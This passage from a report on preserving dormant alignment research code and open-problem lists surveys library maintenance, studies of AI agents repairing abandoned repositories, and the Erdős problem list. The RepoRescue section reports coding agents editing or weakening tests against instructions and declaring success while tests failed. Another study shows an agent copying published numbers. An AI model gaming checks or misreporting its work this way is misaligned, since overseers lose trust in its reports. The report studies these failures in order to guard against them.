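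Version 2 launched with support for roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 individual models, because models that share an architecture can share an adapter. Larson's new tests compare each wrapped model with its original. Somebody must still write an adapter for each new architecture, and Larson describes support for several newer designs as a rough proof of concept. He is building a tool that would use Anthropic's model Claude to draft the adapters.

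The wrapper reduces the work of adding models but ties TransformerLens more closely to Hugging Face's code. When Hugging Face reorganises a model, a maintainer may have to fix the adapter. That is a smaller job than rewriting the model, but it will recur as long as people want to use current versions of both libraries.

### What version 3.0 changed for old experiments

Maintenance keeps a library working with new models, but it can break experiments written for earlier versions. During the 1.x series of TransformerLens, the developers renamed some of the keys that users' code relied on, and Meyer discovered several of the changes when he tried to update old demonstrations. He concluded that nobody could reliably move a project from version 1.0 to 1.17 without editing it. He adopted semantic versioning from version 2.0, which means developers remove features only when the first number of the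 version changes, so users can tell which upgrades might break their code.

Version 3.0 made several changes of this kind, and Larson plans more.

| Change | Effect on an old experiment |
|---|---|
| Removal of the `move_model` option and the `cache_all` function | Code that uses either one fails until somebody edits it |
| No `n_devices`, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` or `n_ctx` in the new loader | A script moved to the new loader needs another way to do these things, such as spreading a large model over several GPUs |
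| No automatic adjustment of weights in the new loader | A script moved to the new loader may run normally and produce different numbers |
| New hook names, such as `hook_in` for `hook_resid_pre` | Old names still work, but Larson may remove them in version 4.0 |
| Deprecation of short model names such as `gpt2` | Short names produce a warning now and will stop working in the next major version |
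| Planned removal of the old loader, `HookedTransformer` | Old scripts can use it throughout version 3, but probably not afterwards |

The change to the weights is the easiest to miss. Many language models normalise their activations before each step of the computation, then multiply them by learned scales g and add learned offsets b. If z is the normalised activation, and the next step applies a matrix W and adds c, the result is

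W(g ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(g))z + (Wb + c)

The two sides are equal, so the old loader could replace W with W diag(g) and c with Wb + c, and drop the separate scales and offsets. This simplified some analyses without changing the model's predictions. The new loader keeps the original W. An experiment that only measures the model's answers should give the same result with either loader, but one that examines the entries of W directly will not. Larson provides a compatibility mode that restores the old adjustments. A newcomer who doesn't know about this mode could spend days looking for a mistake in the original paper.

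A group that wants its work to be revivable has reason to keep two versions of its code. A saved environment with the exact original libraries gives a successor the best chance of reproducing an old result, but it won't load models that came out later. A copy that works with the current library lets the successor try the method on those newer models, though its results may differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the research.

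### A library whose releases stopped

More commonly, a library stops getting new releases, as tuned-lens did. It came from FAR AI, an alignment research non-profit, and helps researchers see how a language model builds up its prediction from layer to layer. For each layer, it trains a small translation step that turns the model's unfinished internal state into a guess at the next word. According to Ecosyste.ms' *tuned-lens*, the developers published eight versions between March and July 2023 and had published no more as of September 2025.

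People were still interested in the package, which had 368 downloads in the month before that date. Its repository had 15 open issues, which are problems or requests reported by users. Somebody changed the repository in August 2025, but no new release had followed by early September. In the two years after version 0.2.0 came out, Colab went from Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.0 to Python 3.12 and PyTorch 2.8. The project's Docker recipe was still based on CUDA 11.8, which Colab had replaced in December 2023.

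People or automated systems can still download tuned-lens, but the downloads don't establish that it installs cleanly alongside current versions of PyTorch and transformers, or that it gives correct results if it does. Someone could check in an afternoon by installing it in an empty environment, running it on a small model and comparing the output with a published figure. If a maintainer repeated this check every few months and recorded which versions worked, a successor would at least know which versions to try first. This would take a few hours a year, far less than the full-time work TransformerLens needed for its redesign.

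Some researchers may prefer to abandon old libraries and write new ones when they need them. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, argue that with the best AI models, building an interpretability tool often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They add that these tools are hard to find and poorly organised, and they launched a public index to help. AI agents may also be able to repair old code. Either way, whoever revives the agenda needs some known correct outputs to check against, because code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing.

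### Abandonment rates in scientific software

Lucid and tuned-lens might make research software seem more prone to abandonment than it is. In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that scientists abandon their code unusually quickly. They used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects in a huge collection of public repositories, and compared them with twice as many non-scientific projects of similar size, age and number of contributors. A project counted as abandoned if nobody had changed its code in the last six months of the data. After statistical adjustment, the scientific projects had about an 8 per cent lower risk of abandonment at any given time.

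The advantage is small, and nearly two thirds of the scientific projects had stopped anyway, with no changes for at least six months. Over a 15-year window, scientific projects survived an average of 6.4 years. Those in computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.7 years. Projects with university participants had a slightly higher risk of abandonment than comparable projects without them, perhaps because students and junior researchers move on. Newer projects also fared worse than older ones.

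The type of software mattered more. Code written for a particular publication survived for an average of 3.9 years, compared with 6.5 for tools serving one scientific field and 7.4 for general scientific infrastructure. Much of an alignment agenda's code belongs to the shortest-lived group. The 3.9-year average probably overstates how long such code lasts, because Malviya Thakur and colleagues included only projects with more than 300 recorded changes, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. This excluded the typical script that one researcher uploads with a paper and never touches again. They cite an earlier study that included such scripts and found a median lifespan of 15 days for computational science repositories.

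Their measure is also based on activity, which is only loosely related to whether the code works. A finished program may work for years without changes, and updates to an active project may keep breaking its users' old experiments. Lucid's repository received its last change about six months after Google removed TensorFlow 1 from Colab, so by this measure the project was still active after its notebooks had stopped working.

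In these results, projects that other software depended on tended to last longer, and only 11 per cent of the publication code had any dependants, compared with 37 per cent of the infrastructure. Some of that difference must come from people choosing to depend on software that already looks reliable. Still, a closing group with one good method and no money for a maintainer could offer it to a library such as TransformerLens or SAELens before publishing another separate package. If the library's maintainer accepts it, someone who already has a reason to keep the library running will look after the group's code too.

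## Repairing abandoned research code with AI agents

Keeping a maintainer for a dormant agenda's code is expensive because somebody has to pay them even in years when nobody uses it. AI agents may be cheaper. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read the error messages, edit files and end the task itself. If an agent can repair old code when a successor needs it, a funder could let the code break and pay for the repair only if the agenda comes back. Tests published in 2026 suggest that this would work for a fair share of ordinary software, but they give much less reason to think that repaired research code will still produce the right numbers.

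### How RepoRescue chose its test cases

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole code repositories that had stopped working. The researchers started with 213 Python packages on GitHub that had at least 100 stars, no changes for two years, and a last release before October 2021. They removed copies and demonstrations by hand, which left 94.

Each package then had to pass its own tests in its old environment and fail the same tests in a modern one, Python 3.13 with current libraries. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the answer. If a package had failed in its old environment too, it would have been unclear what a successful repair should restore. One of the researchers rebuilt each old environment from the package's own record of library versions or, if there was none, from the versions available when somebody last changed the code.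 Only 47 of the 94 packages met both conditions. Dormant packages often failed even under the version of Python they were written for, because other libraries had since changed.

Because 47 was a small sample, the team added 146 snapshots of active projects. Each snapshot captured the code just before the maintainer fixed a compatibility problem, so the team had a human repair to compare with the agent's. They also assembled 122 dormant Java repositories from 232 candidates, after updating the build settings themselves so that only faults in the code remained.

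The agent received the broken repository and the modern environment, but no description of the fault. It had to change the source code until the old tests passed. It was told not to edit the tests, change the required library versions or install anything.

### Pass rates and edited tests

The best of the five systems, GPT-5.2 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, got the tests to pass in 51.8 per cent of the 193 Python repositories. At least one system succeeded in 62.7 per cent, so a successor whose first agent fails has some reason to try another. Pyupgrade, which rewrites outdated Python by fixed rules, repaired 14.5 per cent.

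Some of these successes came from changing the tests, despite the instructions. When Lin and colleagues removed the test edits and reran everything, Codex's success rate fell only slightly, to 49.7 per cent. The other four systems, which ran different models in Anthropic's Claude Code tool, had success rates of 36.8 to 51.3 per cent before the rerun and 19.7 to 24.4 per cent after it.

About 90 per cent of the forbidden edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an abandoned testing library with a current one, rather than attempts to cheat. The rest skipped or weakened tests. Human maintainers also changed tests in 9.9 per cent of their fixes, but the agents relied on such edits far more often than they needed to. The model Kimi K2.5 repaired 41.5 per cent of the repositories when the researchers blocked test edits, compared with 22.8 per cent when they allowed the edits and removed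 them afterwards. A successor should therefore make the tests read-only before an agent starts work.

Agents had the most trouble when several parts of a program had to change together. Codex passed all 14 repositories that needed this kind of repair, while no other system passed more than two. Agents also declared success while tests were visibly failing, in roughly a third to three quarters of failed sessions, depending on the system.

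### Restored packages in practical use

The 47 abandoned packages are the closest match to a dormant agenda's code. Agents got the old tests to pass in 34 of them. The researchers then installed those 34 in a clean environment and tried to use them as a user would.

Five of the 34 were doubtful repairs, because the agent had changed nothing relevant or the package had not needed repair. Seven more failed in normal use, for example because a fresh installation lacked a data file. The other 22 worked. The researchers then tested the behaviour each patch affected and found five patches had introduced new faults. Another five packages had faults the agent had not caused. That left 12 of the original 47 packages, about a quarter, with a relevant repair and no known problem.

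Some of the new faults would be dangerous in an experiment. One kind of patch caught every error and let the program continue, so a user might get a wrong answer where the old code would have stopped. Code can also pass its tests and still be broken. PyCG, a tool that maps which functions in a program call which others, crashed on loading because it needed a module that setuptools, a Python packaging library, no longer included. Fixing that exposed another crash when PyCG was used through newer software, a case that none of its 29 tests covered.

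### Checks that miss a changed result

Software packages usually have tests that check their answers. Research code often has only an example script, and people assume the code works if the script runs to the end. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (Shulepov, 2026) measured how well such checks detect changes to an experiment. For each of 39 cases from machine-learning research repositories, Shulepov chose in advance one existing check, such as a test suite or a documented example. He also chose one small change to the experiment that the check should detect if it protected the result.

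Only 13 of the 39 cases ran at first. Shulepov then tried to restore the others by rebuilding their software environments, without altering the source code or weakening the check. This brought the total that ran to 24. The obstacles included libraries that would no longer install, removed functions, undocumented requirements and specialised hardware. Larger studies have found similar problems. Trisovic and colleagues, whom Shulepov cites, ran thousands of research-code files from public datasets in clean environments. A large fraction failed, though tidying the code got some of them to run.

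There were four kinds of change:

- adding one to the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices
- allowing a newer version of a library where the authors had required an exact one
- no longer keeping the same mix of categories in the training and test data
- adding one to the number of parts into which the program divides the data for repeated testing

One of the 24 changes had no effect. The existing checks detected 2 of the remaining 23, or 8.7 per cent. Both involved installing a newer library, after which the program failed to finish. The check tested only for that failure.

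A repair can easily change a program's results without anyone noticing. Suppose 5 per cent of a set of prompts are harmful and a researcher holds back 100 prompts for testing. If the program preserves this proportion, the test set contains five harmful prompts. If a repair drops the option that preserves this proportion, the test set will usually contain between one and nine by chance. The program still runs and prints a detection score, but the score may depend on a single harmful prompt. An automatic check that only tests whether the program finished will pass both versions. Moving an old script to the new loader in TransformerLens could cause a similar error.

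The 8.7 per cent figure needs some caution because the sample was small and not random, and 11 of the 23 checks were worked examples whose developers may only have wanted to show how to use the code. A sound conclusion should also survive a different random seed, so a check's failure to detect a changed seed is less worrying than its failure to detect the altered data split. Even so, the result weakens any argument that a repair must be correct because the old checks pass.

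### Later tests on published results

Agents can pass a weak check with a faulty repair, so testing whether they can recover a published number is more informative. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the original code and data from 54 social-science papers. Many of these archives had missing libraries or file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, fixed every such problem and answered 93.4 per cent of the questions about results correctly. It got every answer right for 78 per cent of the papers. However, apart from ten deliberately included impossible cases, the researchers kept only results that they had reproduced identically in three runs of their own.

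In those ten cases, essential data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. Claude always did so when it had only the code and data. When the researchers also gave it the published paper, its accuracy on these cases fell to 63.3 per cent, because it tended to copy the paper's number. Anyone restarting an agenda risks the same error, since they will naturally give the agent everything the old group left behind.

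*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in machine learning. It tested whether agents could reproduce one result, chosen in advance, from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major conference. Where the original researchers had released their code, data and trained weights, the best of four agents reproduced 41 per cent of the results. The best rate was 27 per cent where the weights were missing and the agent had to retrain the model, and 15 per cent where there was no code.

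These groups contain different papers, so the gaps between them may not come entirely from the missing materials. The papers were also less than a year old, so their software had had little time to go out of date. The low rates mostly reflect the difficulty of getting a correct number from released files, and reviving a dormant agenda would also mean dealing with outdated software. The most common mistake was writing out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of the available computing time, so most agents gave up or declared success long before the time ran out.

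Agents also depend on released materials in other fields. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the strongest agent succeeded on 53 per cent of claims overall, but nearly all the other agents failed almost every time they had only the paper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents without the original code could recover individual estimates in social science but had more trouble with whole tables and papers.

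Reimplementing research is difficult for people too. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5 per cent. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that his success rate rose to 85 per cent when the original authors helped.

### Why alignment code may be harder to repair

The repositories in RepoRescue were unusually easy to check. The Python ones had a median of 165 tests each, and the abandoned ones had all attracted a fair number of users. An agent repairing a typical research repository would have much less to guide it. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined repositories linked from papers at three major machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that few had automated tests. At ICML, one of the three, only 39.2 per cent had a standard file listing the libraries the code needed,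 though some others may have listed them elsewhere.

Research code also tends to depend on one person. In *SemRepo*, Rafay, Susanti and colleagues (2026) scored 20,000 research repositories for the risk that their results could not be reproduced, and rated 46.4 per cent as high-risk. Repositories in that group had an average of 1.06 contributors and about 25 recorded changes. The score counts having a single contributor as a risk, so it can't prove that such code fails more often. But the low average suggests that a large share of research code has no second contributor who could tell a successor what the output should look like.

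Alignment experiments often study a particular model, such as one trained to behave deceptively. If the weights are lost, an agent can train a replacement but can't establish that the new model has the same internal features. A paper's claim about one feature or circuit may then be impossible to check, even if the new model scores as well as the original.

Some of this work also runs on a company's private models and computing clusters. An agent outside the company can't repair calls to internal services it can't reach. It also couldn't cheaply repeat the largest experiments, such as training Gemma Scope 2. The *RECLAIM* benchmark avoided both problems by excluding papers with inaccessible materials and choosing results that needed no more than 96 hours on one high-end GPU.

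### Why present agents may do better

The models in these studies are already dated. RepoRescue used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. By September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues were using Claude Sonnet 5 to grade the work of four agents, none of which ran on one of the strongest commercial models. Earlier results suggest that scores on this kind of task can rise quickly. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published code, the best agent scored 19 per cent in 2024. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later score of 51.1 per cent, and Salunkhe and colleagues describe the benchmark as effectively solved.

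RepoRescue's rules also made repair harder than it would be in practice. Its agents had one attempt and no human help, and they could not change which library versions a package used, although maintainers had done so in 29.8 per cent of the fixes the researchers collected. Of the 67 Python repositories that no system repaired, 25 passed at least 95 per cent of their tests after the best attempt. A programmer could probably finish repairing some of those in an afternoon.

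Better agents should therefore make broken code a smaller obstacle to a restart. But they can't work out from the code alone which of two plausible numbers the original group obtained, or recover deleted weights. Money spent on a dormant agenda's code should go first to recording the original results and saving the weights.

### What to save before the team leaves

Most of the records that would help a later repair are cheap to make while the code still runs.

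| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile, a list of exact library versions | Which version of each library the experiment used | The libraries themselves, which may disappear from public servers |
| Container, such as a Docker image | The libraries and most of the surrounding software, ready to run | The GPU driver and the hardware |
| Archived weights | The trained models that the results describe | How to load them, unless the team saves that code too |
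| Expected outputs | The numbers that the original code produced from known inputs, and how much they normally vary | Whether the original result was right |
| Small end-to-end test | A complete run from input to final number, on a model small enough for one computer | Whether the full-size experiment still works |
| Deposit in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code | The code and the history of changes to it | Weights, large datasets and the software environment |

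A team can make a basic list of its Python library versions with one command, `pip freeze > requirements.txt`. If the team forgets, a successor may still be able to reconstruct a working set from the date of the code's last change, as RepoRescue did. Missing model weights and expected outputs are much harder to reconstruct, so a team with only one day left should save those first.

The expected outputs should include intermediate values as well as the headline result. For an interpretability experiment, these might be the activations at two or three layers for a fixed prompt. If the final number comes out wrong, the successor can see where the calculation first departs from the original. The team should keep some of these values in a separate file that the repairing agent cannot read. Otherwise the agent may copy them, as Claude did with the published papers, and the successor will have nothing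 independent to check the repair against.

The small test should compare the program's result with a saved number, not just check that the program finishes. To check the test itself, the team can borrow Shulepov's method by deliberately changing the data split or the layer under study and seeing whether the test fails. If it still passes, it won't catch a bad repair to that part of the experiment either.

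Depositing the code in an independent archive protects against broken links. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from five major machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and their tables show that about 27 per cent of the links identified as code in 2021 papers did not lead to a repository they could download. Most of these links did not work, and a few led to something else. The team should also add a licence, which about half the repositories in Wolter and Veeramacheneni's survey lacked. Without one, a successor can read the code on GitHub but may have no right to build on it.

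### The fall in code release in 2025

These repairs depend on researchers releasing their code, and fewer may now be doing so. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the conferences they studied. The decline is clearest in their tables for training code, which a successor needs if the weights are lost. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with training code fell from 47 to 36 per cent at NeurIPS, but only from 40 to 39 per cent at ICML. If papers that release only testing code also count, the share hardly changed at ICML or ICLR.

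The fall at NeurIPS may be partly due to measurement error. The researchers used a language model to find the code links, and 41 per cent of those it found for 2025 failed to download, up from 25 per cent the year before. Some authors also post their code months after a conference, so the newest figures could still rise. The decline therefore isn't yet strong evidence of a lasting change. The simplest response for a funder is to withhold a closing project's final payment until it releases its code and weights.

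### Upkeep compared with repair on demand

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will restart an agenda within five years. A day spent archiving materials is then worthwhile if it would save the successor more than five days. Archiving the weights and a few expected outputs could easily do that, since the successor may otherwise have to retrain the model and work out whether it matches the original. Full-time maintenance over the same five years would have to save the successor 25 years of work, which is implausible for the code of a single agenda even if agents never improve.

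An agent could install the code on current software once a year and run the small test at little cost. If a file had disappeared, the funder would find out while someone might still have a copy. Fixing every incompatibility as it appears is less useful, because the successor will have newer agents and will need the code to work only with the software of that time.

A shared library such as TransformerLens is worth keeping up to date because active researchers use it every day and lose time whenever it breaks. A dormant agenda's code has no such users, so its funder can reasonably let it go out of date once the materials are in an archive and someone outside the original team has used them to run the small test and get the expected number.

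## Maintained problem lists: interpretability and the Erdős problems

A successor with the old weights and a few known outputs can check that the old experiments still work, but also has to decide what to try next. A list of open problems helps with that decision, and it costs almost nothing to store because it is only text. But it goes out of date, and a newcomer who trusts an old list may spend months on a question that somebody has already answered.

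### What a useful entry contains

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. One of the oldest is a good model for an entry. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 qualify, but 1, 2 and 3 do not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

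An entry should give a precise statement like this and explain why the problem matters. Erdős called this one "perhaps my first serious problem", and it dates from 1931, when he was 18, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

It should also record what people have tried. Here a short count already gives a weak answer. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, and their totals are all different and lie between 0 and nN, so

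nN + 1 ≥ 2ⁿ

and N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Moser improved this to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. From the other side, the powers of two give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Bohman found sets that bring N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. With these bounds in front of them, newcomers can see how much is still unknown and whose methods to read first.

The entry also has to specify what would count as a solution. Here, that is either a proof that the fixed fraction exists or a family of sets in which N becomes an ever smaller share of 2ⁿ. Finally, the entry has to give the problem's current status, which changed in 2026 when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found such a family.

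### Neel Nanda's 200 problems

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as a series of posts, mostly one per area. The posts cover toy language models, circuits (groups of components that perform a task together), models trained on algorithmic problems, and superposition, the overlapping storage of features, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to undo. He rated the problems by difficulty and wrote a companion guide for people who needed to learn the basics first. He described his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as partly an advertisement for the list.

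Readers built the status records that the posts lacked. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* put the problems into one table that people could sort by difficulty, and was also meant to stop them duplicating each other's work. A community tracker had separate columns for finished work, projects in progress and people who wanted help. Both suggest there was demand for such records, but they don't measure how many problems were solved. They also depended on researchers entering their own projects, so a blank cell could mean that nobody had tried a problem or that nobody had recorded the attempt.

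In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that the sequence was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, it didn't discuss SAEs, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to find time for a second version. The entries on superposition have probably aged the most, because SAEs address that problem directly. A general warning like Nanda's takes a few minutes to write and can save newcomers from bad choices, but they still can't tell from it which of the 200 problems remain good.

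An update would soon have been out of date too, because eight months after Nanda wrote the note, his team at Google DeepMind stepped back from basic SAE research.

By then Sharkey and colleagues had published their own list, in January 2025, with Nanda among its 29 authors. It carries more weight than one person's opinion, and the contributors get credit for a journal article, which they wouldn't get for correcting a spreadsheet. But the article has no place to record that somebody has answered a question or that a method has lost favour. A reader in 2030 will have to search five years of literature, problem by problem, to learn which ones remain open.

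### How Thomas Bloom keeps the Erdős list

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he meant the list for himself and put it on a website so he could reach it from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the site's code. Erdős had scattered the problems over more than 1,000 papers, sometimes in ambiguous wording, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each.

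Every problem has its own page. Bloom's page for *Erdős Problem #143* credits a partial result to three mathematicians, links to a related problem, and notes that someone has written the problem's statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Visitors can register that they are working on the problem, want collaborators, or think it is tractable.

The status labels come from a shared repository that Bloom maintains with Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Bloom explained in a chat archived by the Lean community (2026) that this lets other people update the labels. Some labels also indicate what kind of answer to look for. For instance, a finite counterexample would settle a problem labelled "falsifiable".

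Quanta Magazine counts 111 Erdős problems that changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, including some whose solutions were years old. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 177 between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. AI systems contributed to many of these, but Willems warns that the dates alone can't show which. Contributors also reversed six changes. The number of unresolved problems rose from 640 to 645 because the list grew by 229.

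In August 2025 Bloom added comments to the site. That autumn Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress he had made without AI on problem 1102. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but after a quick exchange agreed that the argument was correct. An outsider had taken a new step that withstood expert criticism, which is the hardest of the three levels of survival. Van Doorn got the question from the list, but he also needed an expert who was reading the comments, and a dormant agenda may not have one.

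A list can also outlast its maintainers. UC San Diego's *About this Website* describes an older collection of 170 Erdős problems in graph theory, which began in 2010 as a summer project for Fan Chung's students. The maintainers it names are students from 2010 to 2012. If a list is kept in a shared repository, someone else can at least correct a problem's status after the original maintainer leaves.

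### "Open" problems that someone had already solved

On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a solution and found none. Bloom advises visitors to do their own literature search before starting work.

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions already in the literature. That Christmas, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, announced an AI proof for problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

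In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave a Google DeepMind research agent all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). An automatic checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a firm verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues classed eight of the remaining 13 as already in the literature and five as apparently new, though Quanta Magazine puts the split at nine and four. None of the five would have made a research paper by itself.

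The experts spent most of their time searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant, not checking proofs. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, though its authors seemed not to know that they had answered him. The site had copied Erdős's wording of problem 75 accurately, but the wording itself was wrong.

One member of the Lean community summed up the paper as a long way of saying that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published". No maintainer knows every relevant article, and a dormant alignment agenda will have the same problem, because researchers in neighbouring fields may answer its questions under other names without having heard of it. An easy precaution is to record in each entry the date of the last literature search and the terms used.

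The list also did some good. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI later solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. So Bloom's volunteer project brought people back to questions nobody was working on, even if most turned out to be easy.

### Epoch's test on 68 open problems

The problems vary so much in difficulty that the number solved is a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult ones. He picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it.

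Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had no internet access but could search an offline collection of papers, and they had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

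Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. During the run, Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about distinct totals, but Epoch did not count that result because it cost $405. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures in all, for more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in the year, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

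The test also went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions from one source or another by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs early that month. But Willems's chart shows no problem newly marked as resolved in the first 17 days of October. Contributors may still have been checking the proofs, but even a list with many volunteers can fall weeks behind.

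### More answers than anyone can check

A funder who revives an agenda in five years will probably give its problem list to AI agents first, and at a few hundred dollars per problem, trying every entry may be reasonable. The Erdős site gives some idea of how much checking this would leave for people. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Tao reported a backlog of nearly twenty claimed solutions to assess. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

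Most attempts fail, and a good list would record the failures too. In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a new database of AI attempts on the Erdős problems, only 1 to 2 per cent of which had succeeded. Tao had warned that people publicise successes and rarely publish failures.

He has since argued, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that AI systems are using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them, and that researchers may respond by keeping promising directions secret. A group that is closing has less reason for secrecy, because its members won't be solving the problems themselves and lose little if an agent solves them first.

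### Alignment problems with and without a measure of success

Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but many alignment problems have no agreed test of success. Two 2026 studies suggest that the lack of such a test matters a great deal when AI agents do the research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, tested AI agents on failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure without making the model much less capable. Across ten failures, the best methods made large improvements, which carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced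 researchers, though the comparison somewhat favoured the agents because each researcher had at most eight hours and only one attempt at proposing a method. However, the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. A successor with a good measure of success may therefore not need much of the old group's judgement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the answers and rejected both, because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue approaches that differ from their own. The studies also differ in much more than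 how precisely they stated the task. Still, the results fit the experience with old code, where agents were much better at getting a program to run than at establishing that its answer was right.

Without a clear test, it is also harder to trust a "solved" label. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A wrong label on an alignment list may never be corrected, whereas on the Erdős site another user can find the 1977 paper and somebody can change the label back.

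### Rewriting a vague problem as a checkable entry

The obvious response is to write alignment problems more like mathematical ones. For example, a checkable version of "Can we tell from a model's internal workings when it is deceiving us?" might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Part of the entry | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Statement | For one named open model, build a detector that reads the model's activations and flags deceptive answers. An answer counts as deceptive if the model gives it when a prompt rewards misleading the user, but answers the same question correctly when asked plainly. |
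| Why it matters | Overseers may be unable to judge a capable model's answers by reading them. |
| What people have tried | Every method tested, with its score and the reason it failed. Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and SAEs on harmful prompts is a related starting point. |
| What counts as a solution | On kinds of situation absent from its training data, the detector catches at least 900 of 1,000 deceptive answers and flags no more than 10 of 1,000 honest ones. An outside group confirms this on hidden examples. |
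| Status | Open, with the maintainer's name and the date of the last literature search. |

An agent could start on this entry today, and someone new to the problem could check the result in an afternoon. But the entry is much narrower than the original question. A detector could pass by recognising the offer of a reward in the prompt, without learning anything about deception. It could also miss a model that misleads people with selected true statements, since the definition covers only wrong answers. And a detector that works on today's model might not work on a more capable one.

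Even a detector that passes honestly could be useless in practice. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, a detector that just meets the standard would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Lowering the permitted false alarm rate would help, but choosing the rate requires knowing how the detector will be used.

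The rewrite also imposes a definition of deception, though working out what deception means may be the most valuable part of the research. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. Definitions can be unclear in mathematics too. In problem 741, "density" has several possible meanings, and an AI agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. For ambiguous problems like this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the version that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, usually the hardest.

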